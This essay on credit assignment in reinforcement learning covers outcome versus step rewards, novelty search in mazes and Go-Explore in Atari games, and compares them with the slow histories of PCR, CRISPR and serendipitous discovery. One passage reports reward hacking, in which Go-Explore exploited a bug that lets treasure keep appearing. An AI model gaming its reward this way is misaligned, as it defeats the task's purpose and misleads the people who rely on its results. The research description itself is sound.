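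This assumes that someone can judge the intermediate state. Emadi acknowledges that this is sometimes impossible, since a component may be testable only after assembly and an odd-looking step in a proof may turn out to be valid. An inspector who makes mistakes also weakens the signal, so each inspection can cover only a shorter stretch.

Scores for single steps can also reward the wrong thing. The earlier policy with a 1% error rate per step would average 99 correct steps out of 100, but it completes the whole chain only 37% of the time. Training on the probability that every step is right would fix this, but the gradient of that probability is close to zero early in training, for the same reason as in the 20-step chain. Emadi therefore proposes starting with the sum of the step scores and gradually shifting to this probability as the policy improves.

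To see whether the mismatch occurs in practice, Emadi scored 50 language-model solutions to GSM8K problems. Eight had wrong final answers even though the automatic scorer marked at least 80% of their steps correct, and in six of those it marked every step correct. The scorer checked only whether the calculations were consistent, so it could not detect a misread problem. The result therefore shows the weakness of the scorer at least as much as the danger of adding up scores.

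### Learning step rewards from totals

Emadi's exponential bound applies to tests that use only the final results. In the model, the learner also sees unlabeled sensor readings, which can help a great deal if the same states recur. Suppose the sensors reliably sort wafers into two groups at every stage but don't show which group is good. An engineer with 10,000 wafers can estimate how often each stage moves wafers between the groups, use the final test to learn which group passes, and multiply the effects of the stages.

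With p = 4%, a 22-point difference shrinks to about 0.4 points over 47 stages. The random error of a directly measured pass rate is about 0.5 points, so a direct comparison would probably miss the difference. The engineer's calculation estimates it to within roughly 5% of its size. Like that calculation, temporal-difference learning benefits from recurring states.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a general result that points in this direction. The learner has a fixed set of trajectories, each with only its total reward, and assumes that this total is a sum of unknown step rewards. It looks for step rewards whose sums best fit the totals, then uses them as if someone had scored every step. For any new policy, the resulting error in the estimated average return is at most of the order of

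H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(|R|/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of trajectories, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a given state to how often the policy that collected the data did so.

Scoring errors at different stages can cancel in one total but show up in another. Suppose a process has two stages, with options A and B at the first and C and D at the second, and the learner scores A one point too high and C one point too low. The total for A followed by C is still right, but the total for A followed by D is one point too high. If the data contain all four combinations, the only error that stays hidden is one that adds the same amount to both options at one stage and subtracts it from both at the other, which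 does not affect the choice between options. The proof extends this idea to long trajectories that pass through shared states.

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards are statistically no harder to learn from than process rewards, up to polynomial factors in the horizon, H. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out the difference more precisely. With one total reward per trajectory, the number of trajectories needed grows as H⁴, compared with a known lower bound of H³ when every step has its own reward. For 50 steps, the extra factor is 50, which is large but far from exponential. The growth rate is still H⁴ if the learner sees only which of two trajectories a judge prefers, although the constants depend on how the judge's choices relate to the rewards.

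Jia and colleagues also studied a learner that can restart attempts from intermediate states, though, as with the chain, this is rarely possible in new research. They proved that such a learner can use the advantage function of any policy as a process reward without changing which policy is best. If actions have predictable effects and the only reward comes at the end, each advantage is the change in the expected final reward, and these changes add up to the final reward minus a constant. Rewarding the expected value itself, instead of its change, can lead to a worse policy, because an attempt can then earn reward at every step for looking promising.

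### Coverage in research

Emadi attributes the difference between the two results to coverage, which gets exponentially worse with the horizon in long processes where any step may fail. How bad coverage is depends on what counts as a state. Suppose a process has 20 steps with two options each, the data come from random choices, and a new policy always takes the right option. If the state records only the current step, the data contain each right option half the time, so C is 2. If the state records the whole history, the data contain the right history only once in about a million attempts, so C is about a million. Jia and colleagues note that the second case applies to language models when the state is all the text so far. Their guarantee still holds, but it may be exponentially weaker.

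Good coverage is not enough either. Ren and Xie studied tasks in which the reward is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, so the reward is a product instead of a sum. They constructed cases with predictable transitions and C of at most 2 in which any learner may need about 2^H trajectories. For 20 steps, their bound requires at least 262,000 trajectories to bring the expected shortfall in success probability below 1/8. If someone scored every step, one trajectory would be enough to find the right option at all 20 steps, since a failed option shows that the other is right.

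If the state also recorded whether any step had failed, the reward would depend only on the last state, which would turn the product into a sum. But random data would then almost never contain the state "20 steps and no failure", so C would again be about a million. The problem is hard because success is rare, so changing the state only moves the exponential difficulty from the form of the reward to the coverage.

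In research, the conditions of Jia and colleagues are most likely to hold for routine steps. Thousands of projects use the same assays, statistical tests and purification methods in different combinations. A partial failure also often leaves something of value, so a sum of step rewards may be a fair approximation. With enough records, the final results could show which methods tend to help. The conditions are much less likely to hold for the steps that make a project original. If nobody has taken a step before, its frequency in the data is zero, C is infinite, and the guarantee no longer limits the error.

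## A maze and a video game in which following the score fails

A step that nobody has taken before has no record of results, so a search needs some other reason to try it. Choosing steps because they seem to bring the goal closer can work badly, as two lines of experiments showed, one with a simulated robot in a maze and the other with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In both, programs did much better when they collected different situations than when they only tried to raise their score.

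### A dead end close to the exit

*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) uses a maze with dead ends that lead towards the exit but stop behind a wall. A robot has 400 time steps to reach the exit. A small neural network steers the robot, using its distance from the walls in six directions and the rough direction of the exit.

An evolutionary algorithm searches for a good network. It keeps a population of 250 networks, copies the highest-scoring ones with small random changes, and discards low-scoring ones. The score is 300 minus the straight-line distance from where the robot stops to the exit.

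Suppose a dead end stops 30 units from the exit, so a robot that parks there scores 270. The open route first leads away from the exit, and a robot that stops halfway along it is 200 units away and scores 100. The second robot's network may need only a few more changes to reach the exit, but the algorithm discards it in favour of networks that steer robots into the dead end.

A reward like this is *deceptive* because increasing it steadily leads away from the best solution. The network that gets halfway is a *stepping stone*, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable even though the two do not resemble each other. Measuring distance along the corridors would solve the problem, but the designer would already have to know the route. *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (Segal and Sipper, 2022) gives an everyday example. Someone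 who wants to reach the 100th floor makes immediate progress by taking the stairs but none while waiting for the elevator.

### Rewarding robots for stopping somewhere new

*Novelty search*, the method that Lehman and Stanley proposed, keeps the evolutionary algorithm and replaces only the score. It works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a description of behaviour. In the maze, this is the robot's final position, so two robots that stop in the same corner count as the same, whatever route they took.
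2. The program runs a new network and records its behaviour x.
3. It finds the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μₖ, in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. The maze experiments used k = 15.
4. The network's novelty is its average distance from them, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ).
5. If the novelty is above a threshold, the behaviour goes into the archive. The threshold rises when many behaviours qualify and falls when none do.
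6. The networks with the highest novelty produce the next ones.

If k is 3, a robot that stops in a crowded dead end, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 2. One that stops in an empty corridor, at distances of 40, 50 and 60, has a novelty of 50. At first a robot can earn a high score by running into a new wall. Once the archive covers the easy places to get stuck, only robots that steer around walls still reach new positions. The archive also keeps the search from returning to places it has already explored. The novelty score doesn't use the distance to the exit, but the program still checks whether each robot has reached the exit so that the search can stop when one does.

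Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on two mazes, with up to 250,000 robots per run. As a control, they also gave the networks random scores.

| Score used for selection | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random number | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average, while the distance score needed about 56,000. In the harder maze, the distance score was no more useful than a random number.

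These mazes were designed to be deceptive, so a task that wasn't is a fairer test. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) used a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible. A robot that starts to swing its legs usually falls over, so scoring by distance can reject the movement that walking requires. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for the distance score. This advantage was much smaller than in the harder maze.

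### A game with hundreds of actions between rewards

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player collects keys and treasure in a series of dangerous rooms. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) explain in *Go-Explore* that the player often has to perform hundreds of precise actions between rewards. Random play almost never scores, for the same reason that it almost never completes the 20-step chain.

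Early deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks as policies or value functions, made little progress. Without a special method for exploration, programs scored 2,500 points or less and never finished the first level, even after as many as 22 billion frames, or roughly twelve years of continuous play. *Pitfall*, another Atari game, is harder. It has 32 positive rewards in 255 rooms and small penalties for many actions, so programs learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start, much as the combination lock's penalties favoured entering the dead state at once.

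The usual remedy was an exploration bonus, or *curiosity bonus*. Some of these bonuses are larger when a network predicts something about a state badly, so they shrink as the state becomes familiar and the predictions improve. In random network distillation, the bonus used in the combination-lock experiment, the network predicts the output of a second network whose random weights never change. By early 2019, the best programs with curiosity bonuses averaged about 11,500 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one had finished the first level in 10% of its runs. None had scored above zero in *Pitfall* under the usual test conditions.

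Ecoffet and colleagues proposed two explanations for these limits. The first is *detachment*, in which the program loses track of a promising area. Suppose it starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, then happens to enter the eastern one and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the western maze still offers a bonus, but the program has already used up the bonuses on the path to it. Its network may also have lost the ability to follow that path while learning the eastern maze. The program with random network distillation had a similar problem when it explored one combination lock and never went back to the other.

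The second is *derailment*, in which the random actions a program takes to explore prevent it from returning to a promising state. Suppose the way back takes 300 precise actions, and any random action ruins it. If 1% of actions are random, the program gets back about 5% of the time. If 5% of actions are random, it gets back about once in five million attempts. A program that explores more at every step therefore reaches fewer of the places where exploration would be useful.

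### Storing states and returning to them

Go-Explore deals with both problems by returning to a situation it has already reached before it starts exploring. It groups similar situations into *cells* and keeps an archive of every cell it has found, with a route to each. In the 2019 version, a cell was a game image reduced to 11 × 8 grey pixels with a few levels of brightness. The program repeatedly chooses a cell, favouring promising ones such as those it has rarely visited. It returns there without any random actions, usually by loading a saved state of the game, and then takes up to 100 random actions. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old route with the new one.

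A simplified version picks a stored state at random and tries one random action from it. In the 20-step chain with four actions, a program with k stored states picks the furthest one with probability 1/k and then the right action with probability ¼, so reaching the next step takes 4k tries on average. Summing over k from 1 to 20 gives 840 tries, compared with 1.1 trillion complete attempts by random play. R-MAX, which also remembers every failed action, was even faster.

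In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the exploration phase used no neural network and finished the first level in 57 of 100 runs. But a saved route is a fixed list of actions, which fails as soon as the game varies slightly, so a second phase trains a neural network to cope with variation. Training starts near the end of a route and works backwards, as in the chain, which is possible because exploration has already found successful routes. Only 40% of training runs worked when the network had a single route to learn from, but all five runs with ten routes each worked.

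The table compares average scores, except for the world record, which is a single game.

| Player | Score in *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|
| Earlier deep reinforcement learning | 2,500 or less |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Best programs with curiosity bonuses, early 2019 | about 11,500 |
| Human expert | 34,900 |
| Go-Explore with shrunken images as cells, 2019 | 43,763 |
| Go-Explore returning with a trained policy | 97,728 |
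| Human world record | 1.2 million |
| Go-Explore with game-specific cells | 1,731,645 |

The last two Go-Explore results come from *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), published in *Nature* in 2021. Both relied on human knowledge of the game, since their cells recorded the player's room, position, keys and level. The comparison with earlier programs is also uneven, because most of those faced random variation throughout training, while most versions of Go-Explore explored a predictable game that they could reset at will. Ecoffet and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that most applications train in a simulator anyway.

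The version that used a trained policy to return to earlier states is the best answer to this objection, because it never loaded a saved state. It scored far lower than the version that loaded saved states, but still well above the human expert.

Go-Explore also found bugs in the game. In 51 of the 57 runs that finished the first level, the highest-scoring route used a bug that keeps the player in a treasure room where gems worth 1,000 points continue to appear. This is *reward hacking*, earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The researchers knew how the game was supposed to work, so they were able to remove these routes before the second phase.

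A robotics experiment in the 2020 paper by Ecoffet and colleagues is closer to practical use. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and place it on a particular shelf, with no reward for anything less. PPO, the policy-gradient method from the combination locks, found no reward in a billion frames. Neither did a program with a curiosity bonus based on the same cells as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves in a fiftieth as many frames, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials. The comparison shows that the cells alone were not enough, but it doesn't separate the value of the archive from the value of loading any saved state.

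Agent57, a different method, also passed human performance on the whole standard set of Atari games in 2020, although Ecoffet and colleagues note that its tests were easier. Researchers have continued to use the archive after moving on from the games. As of 2026, systems that search for new programs and mathematical constructions also keep collections of partial solutions.

### Stepping stones and ambitious goals

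Stanley and Lehman drew a much broader conclusion from the maze. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they question whether objectives should drive ambitious pursuits at all. A distant goal depends on many stepping stones that seldom resemble it, so a score for resemblance to the goal rejects the results that would eventually lead there. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they argue that the more ambitious the objective is, the less informative its gradient becomes. The book's examples include rock and roll, which grew out of jazz and blues without anyone trying to invent it. Accidental discoveries in science, such as the use of Brock's bacteria, fit the same pattern.

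Their best-known experimental evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website on which visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, chose the most appealing, and received a new set with small random changes. Visitors could publish their results for others to continue from. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) reports that visitors arrived at a picture of a skull after 74 generations. In an earlier experiment, the two researchers had made this picture the target of an automatic search with the same evolutionary algorithm. All 20 attempts failed, although each ran for 30,000 generations. Searches for a butterfly and other interesting images also failed.

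This is good evidence that resemblance to a finished picture can be a useless guide to making it, but weaker evidence that people do better without goals. The visitors had not set out to make that skull and would have accepted any attractive image, whereas the automatic search had to reproduce one picture the researchers had chosen afterwards. Visitors who had to produce the same skull from scratch might also have failed. The example of rock and roll has a similar weakness, because nobody counts the musical experiments that led nowhere.

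Stanley and Lehman could reply that this is their point, since important discoveries are often things nobody was looking for. But this helps only a researcher who will accept any interesting result. Picbreeder doesn't show that undirected search would find a treatment for a particular disease any sooner.

Picbreeder's visitors also brought a great deal of knowledge. They could recognise symmetry and see a face or an animal in a vague shape long before it was finished, so their taste in effect served as a value function for stepping stones. Woolley and Stanley tested human judgement on the robot mazes by letting a person pick promising robots while novelty search supplied new candidates. This combination was three to four times as fast as novelty search alone. A person who looks at robots in a maze presumably has some idea of what they are for, so the method may still have an unwritten objective.

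The maze results support a more limited claim than the book's, and they don't justify ignoring the score on every task. In the easier maze, selecting by the distance score succeeded in every run, while random selection succeeded in about half. In the harder maze, the score gave no advantage but did no measurable harm. How far a score misleads depends on the task and is difficult to know before somebody has solved it, so it makes sense to keep some results that score badly but differ from the rest.

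In slides for a 2014 workshop on innovation, Stanley describes how a group can do this without any member giving up a goal. He argues that it is in each person's interest for others not to follow the path that person thinks is right, because they may produce stepping stones the person later needs.

### Choosing which differences matter

Novelty search works best when a task limits what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls of the harder maze, so robots could drive out into unlimited empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the distance score, which was not a significant difference. A robot could earn a high novelty score by stopping at a new point outside the maze, which required no ability to steer around walls.

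Much of research is also like a maze without outer walls, because there is always something new to try. A chemist could measure the boiling point of a new mixture every day for a lifetime without learning anything important. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017) note in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* that in a large space of behaviours, novelty search can spend most of its effort on regions that will never lead to a good solution.

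The description of behaviour also matters, though the amount of detail matters less than one might expect. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times as it moved through the maze, instead of only at the end, and novelty search did about as well as before. When they divided the maze into a coarse grid of 4 × 4 squares, novelty search still reached the exit but needed about three times as many robots. It did much worse when the description was the robot's distance from the exit, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Two robots on opposite sides of a wall can be equally far from the exit, so a dead end can have the same description as a position on the way out.

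The final position was a good choice because the task was to reach a place. Meyerson and Miikkulainen point out that designers usually choose descriptions that fit the goal, and that a robot's final position is more relevant to solving a maze than the direction it faces. The description therefore brings back part of the objective. Doing the same in basic research would require knowing which differences between results are important before knowing what the results are good for. Grouping the pools of Yellowstone into states raised the same difficulty.

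Novelty search also doesn't reward improvements to a solution it has already found. Once one robot has reached the exit, another that gets there faster ends in the same place and scores almost nothing for novelty. Segal and Sipper saw this in their own maze, where novelty search got around an obstacle but had trouble improving its solution. They addressed this by selecting part of the population by reward and the rest by novelty, and increasing the novelty share whenever the reward stopped rising. Another method, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into bins and keeps the highest-scoring solution in each.

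Such combinations need care, because a score can also eliminate stepping stones. Meyerson and Miikkulainen built a small example in which three existing methods each had to delete one of four solutions. A slight change in the behaviour of one solution caused all three to delete another solution at the far end of the range, which left a much less varied collection.

### Going back in a laboratory

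Go-Explore needs a description of states too, but its most demanding requirement is being able to return to them. A simulator can restore any saved state exactly, with almost no computation. A microbiologist can do something similar by freezing a strain of bacteria and thawing it years later. Nobody can restore a patient to an earlier stage of a disease or repeat last summer's weather for a second field season.

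When researchers have no copy of a state, they have to repeat the steps that led to it before each try. In the 20-step chain, the 840 tries would then take about 6,200 actions in total. If each action took a day, the search would last about 17 years instead of a little over two, even if every repetition worked. If each repeated step failed 5% of the time, an attempt to return to the last stored state, 19 steps from the start, would succeed only 38% of the time.

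Ecoffet and colleagues note that in an environment with random events, a program may be unable to return to a state it reached by luck, even if it takes the best possible actions. Their version with a trained policy avoids relying on such luck, because it has to reach each state again under the same random conditions before it can explore from there. A laboratory applies a similar test when it repeats a surprising result before starting a project that depends on it.

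## Scientific findings whose use appeared decades later

Scientists can build on someone else's result without repeating all the steps that led to it, as long as the result was preserved. In 1969, Brock and his student Hudson Freeze described *Thermus aquaticus* in a journal. They also deposited a living culture in a public collection. A biotechnology company obtained the culture from that collection in the 1980s.

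### From a hot spring to a billion copies of DNA

Brock studied microbial ecology, or how microbes live in their natural surroundings. He later told UW-Madison, where he became a professor, that he had been looking for "a simple system" for basic research in this field. Most biologists then believed that life, or at least photosynthetic life, was impossible above 160 °F (71 °C). NASA's *Paving the Way for Astrobiology in Earth's Extremes* describes how Brock and Freeze lowered microscope slides into Yellowstone's hot springs and collected them a few days later. They found microorganisms on every slide.

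Other microbiologists could have found these organisms earlier with a hotter incubator and a reason to use one. They had been growing heat-loving bacteria at 55 °C, according to the Encyclopedia of Life, but many of the species Brock studied need more than 70 °C.

Brock and Freeze named their bacterium in *Thermus aquaticus gen. n. and sp. n., a nonsporulating extreme thermophile* (1969). A year later, they reported that one of its enzymes stays active at high temperatures. They could expect its other enzymes to do so too, but they couldn't have known that anyone would want to copy DNA in water close to boiling.

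The next part of the chain came from a different direction. In 1971, Gobind Khorana's group, which was working on the synthesis of genes, proposed a way to copy a chosen stretch of DNA. *A Novel Continuous-Flow PCR Microdevice Operated by a Single Heat Source* credits the group with the first version of the idea, which has three steps:

1. Heat separates the two strands of the DNA.
2. Short pieces of DNA, called *primers*, attach to the strands at either end of the chosen stretch.
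3. An enzyme called a DNA polymerase extends each primer into a new strand.

Each round can double the number of copies, so 30 rounds can turn one molecule into about a billion.

In 1976, Alice Chien and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati purified the DNA polymerase now known as *Taq* from the bacterium *Thermus aquaticus* in order to characterise it. According to *DNA polymerases as useful reagents for biotechnology*, the work was Chien's master's project and nobody foresaw how famous the enzyme would become. By then, papers had described the bacterium, the enzyme and the scheme for copying DNA, but nobody combined them for years. One reason was that chemists still made primers slowly and biologists knew few DNA sequences from which to design them.

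Kary Mullis, a chemist at the company Cetus, came up with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) in 1983. The version Cetus published in 1985 used a polymerase from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Each round began with heating to 95 °C, which destroyed the enzyme, so researchers had to add more every time.

The company now needed a polymerase that survives 95 °C. *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property on development* reports that the Cetus team tested several heat-loving species before choosing *Thermus aquaticus*. Gelfand and Stoffel led the purification, which took three weeks of overtime. Cetus presented the enzyme, *Taq* polymerase, in a 1988 paper. With it, a machine could run all the rounds in one closed tube by changing only the temperature.

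This last step was easy to evaluate, because a chemist can heat an enzyme and see within hours whether it still works. The same test would have had the same result in 1969, but nobody then had a reason to regard that result as a success.

Most of the money from PCR went to those involved in the last steps of its development. *Extremophiles and biotechnology* puts the royalties at more than $2 billion over the life of the patents. Mullis, who shared the 1993 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, received a $10,000 bonus from Cetus, and Yellowstone National Park received nothing.

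### The many contributors to CRISPR

The history of CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place, began in 1987, when researchers at Osaka University studying a gene in *E. coli* found repeated DNA sequences next to it that they could not explain. In 1993, Francisco Mojica in Spain reported similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe only distantly related to *E. coli*. The repeats probably had a function, since such different organisms shared them, but he had no good way to find out what it was.

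In 2005, three groups independently reported that some of the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested that the microbes keep a record of past infections. They found the matches by searching public databases, which had contained far fewer virus sequences in 1993. Several journals had rejected Mojica's paper before one accepted it.

Researchers at Danisco, a food company, confirmed the idea in 2007. They wanted bacteria for yoghurt and cheese that could survive viruses, and they showed that adding a piece of viral DNA between the repeats made a strain resistant to that virus. In 2012, the teams of Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna showed that researchers could direct Cas9, a protein in this defence, to cut a DNA sequence of their choice. Virginijus Šikšnys's team in Lithuania independently reported similar results within a few months. Early in 2013, several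 laboratories used Cas9 to edit human cells. In late 2023, 36 years after the report from Osaka, British regulators approved the first treatment that uses Cas9, for two inherited blood disorders.

This history spanned several projects. The food company had a commercial reason to study virus resistance and would have benefited even if nobody had ever edited a human gene. If its researchers had been credited only for medical treatments, they would have waited 16 years for a reward they were not working towards.

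### Serendipity and its types

Horace Walpole coined the word *serendipity* in 1754 for finding, by accident and sagacity, things one was not looking for. Scholars of research now generally use it for discoveries that are both unexpected and beneficial. Heinze (2005) quotes a narrower definition from 1948 by the sociologist Robert Merton, which requires an "unanticipated, anomalous, and strategic datum" that leads to a new theory or extends an old one. Brock's slides would meet this definition even without the later invention of PCR, because they contradicted the accepted temperature limit and helped to start a field.

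Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, used Merton's archive to collect 118 examples and sorted them by whether the researchers were trying to solve a specific problem and by what kind of problem the discovery solved.

| Type | Specific problem in mind? | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Investigators of a mustard gas explosion in 1943 noticed that soldiers' white blood cell counts had fallen, which led to modern chemotherapy |
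| Mertonian | Yes | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Goodyear had tried for a decade to make rubber withstand heat when he accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Bushian | No | An existing problem | Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar when a sweet taste on his hands led him to saccharin |
| Stephanian | No | A later problem | Benedictus dropped a coated flask that cracked but held together, then learned of car accidents in which flying glass had injured people |

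The discovery of *Thermus aquaticus* best fits the Stephanian type of serendipity, because the problem it solved did not yet exist in 1969. The team at Cetus looked for a heat-stable enzyme in heat-loving bacteria and found one, so their search was not serendipitous.

The boundaries between the types are blurred. Yaqub notes that a sugar import company had set up Fahlberg's research programme, so his work was more targeted than it seems. The examples also only had to be plausible, and Merton had been unable to verify many of the anecdotes people sent him. The collection is therefore useful for telling kinds of luck apart, but not for estimating how common each kind is.

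Targeted research can also lead to unexpected discoveries. Pasteur's work for the French wine industry helped to establish bacteriology, and radio astronomy began with Bell Labs' attempt to remove static from telephone calls. Yaqub concludes that serendipity does not necessarily strengthen the case for basic research or weaken the case for targeted research.

### Three attempts to assign credit backwards

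In the 1960s and 1970s, three groups of American researchers tried to replace such anecdotes with counts. Each group started from successful technologies or treatments and worked backwards to the research behind them.

In the first, Project Hindsight, teams of scientists and engineers from the US Department of Defense took 20 weapon systems and looked for science and technology that each system used but its predecessor did not. They traced every contribution back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports 710 events and estimates that a more thorough search would have found two to three times as many.

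The teams looked only at events after 1945. They classified 91% as technology and 9% as science, and traced 0.3%, or about two events, to undirected science. The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected research, then commissioned a study called TRACES (1968). It followed five civilian innovations back as far as the 1850s. One was the magnetic ferrite used in computer memory, which TRACES followed back to work on crystals in 1895.

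In 1976, the physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a similar study of ten advances in treating heart and lung disease. With the help of specialists, they selected 529 articles that they considered essential to those advances.

| Study | Successes traced | Earliest research included | Credit to undirected or basic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 weapon systems | 1945 | 0.3% of events |
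| TRACES | 5 civilian innovations | 1850s | About 70% of events |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 medical advances | No fixed limit | 62% of key articles |

The last column mixes definitions. Comroe and Dripps counted an article as basic if it investigated how something works, even if the researchers had a disease in mind. Their figure for articles with no clinical aim, 41%, is more comparable to the other two studies' figures for undirected research.

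The disagreement is partly due to how far back the search went. In Project Hindsight, directed basic research typically took about nine years to reach a weapon system, while some undirected research took 20 or more. The Polaris A-1 missile entered service in 1960, so a search that stopped at 1945 would have missed any research that took more than 15 years to contribute to it.

The history of PCR also depends on how far back a historian looks. The ten years before the 1988 version don't include Brock's bacterium, Khorana's scheme or Chien's enzyme. A 15-year window includes only the enzyme. A 20-year window includes all three, and makes PCR look like a success of basic research rather than of a company's engineering.

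We can use the dates of the events in TRACES to estimate how much a shorter window would have changed its result. About 70% of the events were undirected research, 20% were research for a specific application, and 10% were development. Of the undirected events, 70% happened at least 20 years before the innovations, compared with 38% of the applied ones. If we assume that all the development happened in the last 20 years, a 20-year window would include 21 undirected, 12 applied and 10 development events out of every 100 in the original study. The undirected share would fall from 70% to about 48%, or to about 37% with a ten-year window.

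Even 37% is more than a hundred times Project Hindsight's figure, so the window cannot fully explain the difference. The choice of successes also mattered. Project Hindsight compared each weapon with an earlier one, so it gave no credit to knowledge that both used, much as a baseline removes the part of a reward that the program already expected. This is reasonable for measuring what improved a missile, but it leaves out the laws of motion and most of electronics. TRACES looked at newer kinds of product, for which less of the necessary science was already in use.

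Counting events also gives each one the same weight. The invention of the transistor, one of the few scientific events in Project Hindsight, counted as much as a minor improvement to a component. Sherwin and Isenson's 1967 summary in *Science*, *Project Hindsight*, attributes the improvement in the weapons mostly to the combined effect of many innovations. If a missile fails when any one of its hundred components is missing, there is no obvious way to divide the credit for its success among them.

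The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering qualified the 0.3% figure. It warned readers not to use the findings to judge the value of basic research as a whole, and doubted that anyone could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics. It also found that useful research often came from people who knew the engineers' problems well. That finding is easier to defend than the 0.3% because it does not depend on adding up shares of credit.

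### Distances and delays in millions of papers

Citation databases let researchers trace these links on a much larger scale. *The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) connected 4.8 million US patents with 32 million research articles. If a patent cites a paper, the paper's distance from that patent is 1. If the patent doesn't cite the paper but cites another paper that does, the distance is 2, and so on.

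"The Dual Frontier: Patented Inventions and Prior Scientific Advance" (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) found that 80% of papers with at least one citation were connected to a later patent through a chain of citations, and that 61% of patents were connected to an earlier paper. The linked papers and patents were typically two to four citations apart. This is strong evidence against the idea that most research stays cut off from technology, and it is consistent with the histories of PCR and CRISPR, in which the earliest papers were several steps from a product.

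A chain of citations is weak evidence that a particular paper contributed to a particular patent. Suppose a patent cites five papers, every paper cites 30 others, and none of these references overlap. The chain then includes 135,000 papers at its fourth step. Some will have been essential, but others will have been cited to mention a rival method or acknowledge a colleague. A citation also does not show what would have happened without the cited work.

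Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied papers that attracted little attention for years and then a great deal. To measure this, they draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year. For each year up to the peak, they take how far the paper's citations fall below the line and divide that gap by the year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. The sum over all the years is the paper's score. A paper with no citations for 30 years and then 60 in the next year scores 870, while one whose citations rise by the same amount each year to the same peak scores 0.

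"Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science", a 2015 study of 22 million papers, found no clear boundary between ordinary papers and "sleeping beauties", whose importance is recognised only years after publication. The papers that scored highest for delayed recognition include Karl Pearson's 1901 work on what is now called principal component analysis, a method for summarising data with many variables. The method became far more useful once computers were common. Many of the late-recognised papers became important outside the field in which they were published, so their first expert readers may have judged them correctly for their own purposes.

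A finding can also attract interest long before its main use appears. Biomol's *The Discovery of Thermus aquaticus* reports that Brock's papers from 1967 and 1969 soon attracted biochemists looking for heat-stable enzymes. A citation-based measure would detect that interest but could miss the delay before PCR.

### How far the comparison with machine learning goes

Like the 20-step chain and the maze, these histories involve long delays and many possible paths. In 1969, *Thermus aquaticus* was one of many newly described bacteria, and there was no sign that it would be the one that mattered to medicine.

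The main obstacle was that nobody could tell which of the possible projects would produce a benefit. The delay mattered less, because a funder who discounts future benefits by 5% a year still values a benefit 19 years away at about 40% of its full value.

The comparison does not hold for what scientists learn along the way. Brock learned within days that microbes lived above the supposed temperature limit, because what he saw on the slides contradicted a prediction. Like R-MAX, and unlike a plain policy-gradient method, he could learn without receiving the final reward.

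A single surprising observation can show a researcher why earlier attempts failed. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall was trying to grow bacteria from the stomachs of patients with gastritis. His laboratory threw away culture plates that showed no growth after 48 hours, and months of attempts failed. Yaqub recounts that over an Easter weekend somebody left the plates in the incubator for five days, and the bacteria grew. Marshall knew how this attempt differed from the others, so he did not need thousands of trials to work out that the longer incubation had made the difference.

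The biologist Salvador Luria recommended somewhat untidy experiments, provided that the experimenter knows where they are untidy. Unexpected results can then appear, and the experimenter can trace them to their cause. The untidiness resembles the random actions a program takes to explore. Tracing a result to its cause is credit assignment, which depends on knowing enough about the experiment to list the possible causes.

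Machine learning can also use signals other than a final reward. A program can learn to predict its observations, as language models do in pre-training, and use those predictions to plan. The comparison with science therefore fails most clearly for systems trained only on final success.

Scientists also share their partial results. Brock, Khorana's group, Chien and the team at Cetus each had a project that could succeed on its own and produce a publication, a degree or a product, so the history of PCR was several shorter attempts rather than one long attempt with a reward at the end. The journals and the culture collection made earlier results and bacteria available to later researchers, much as Go-Explore's archive lets an agent resume from states it has already reached.

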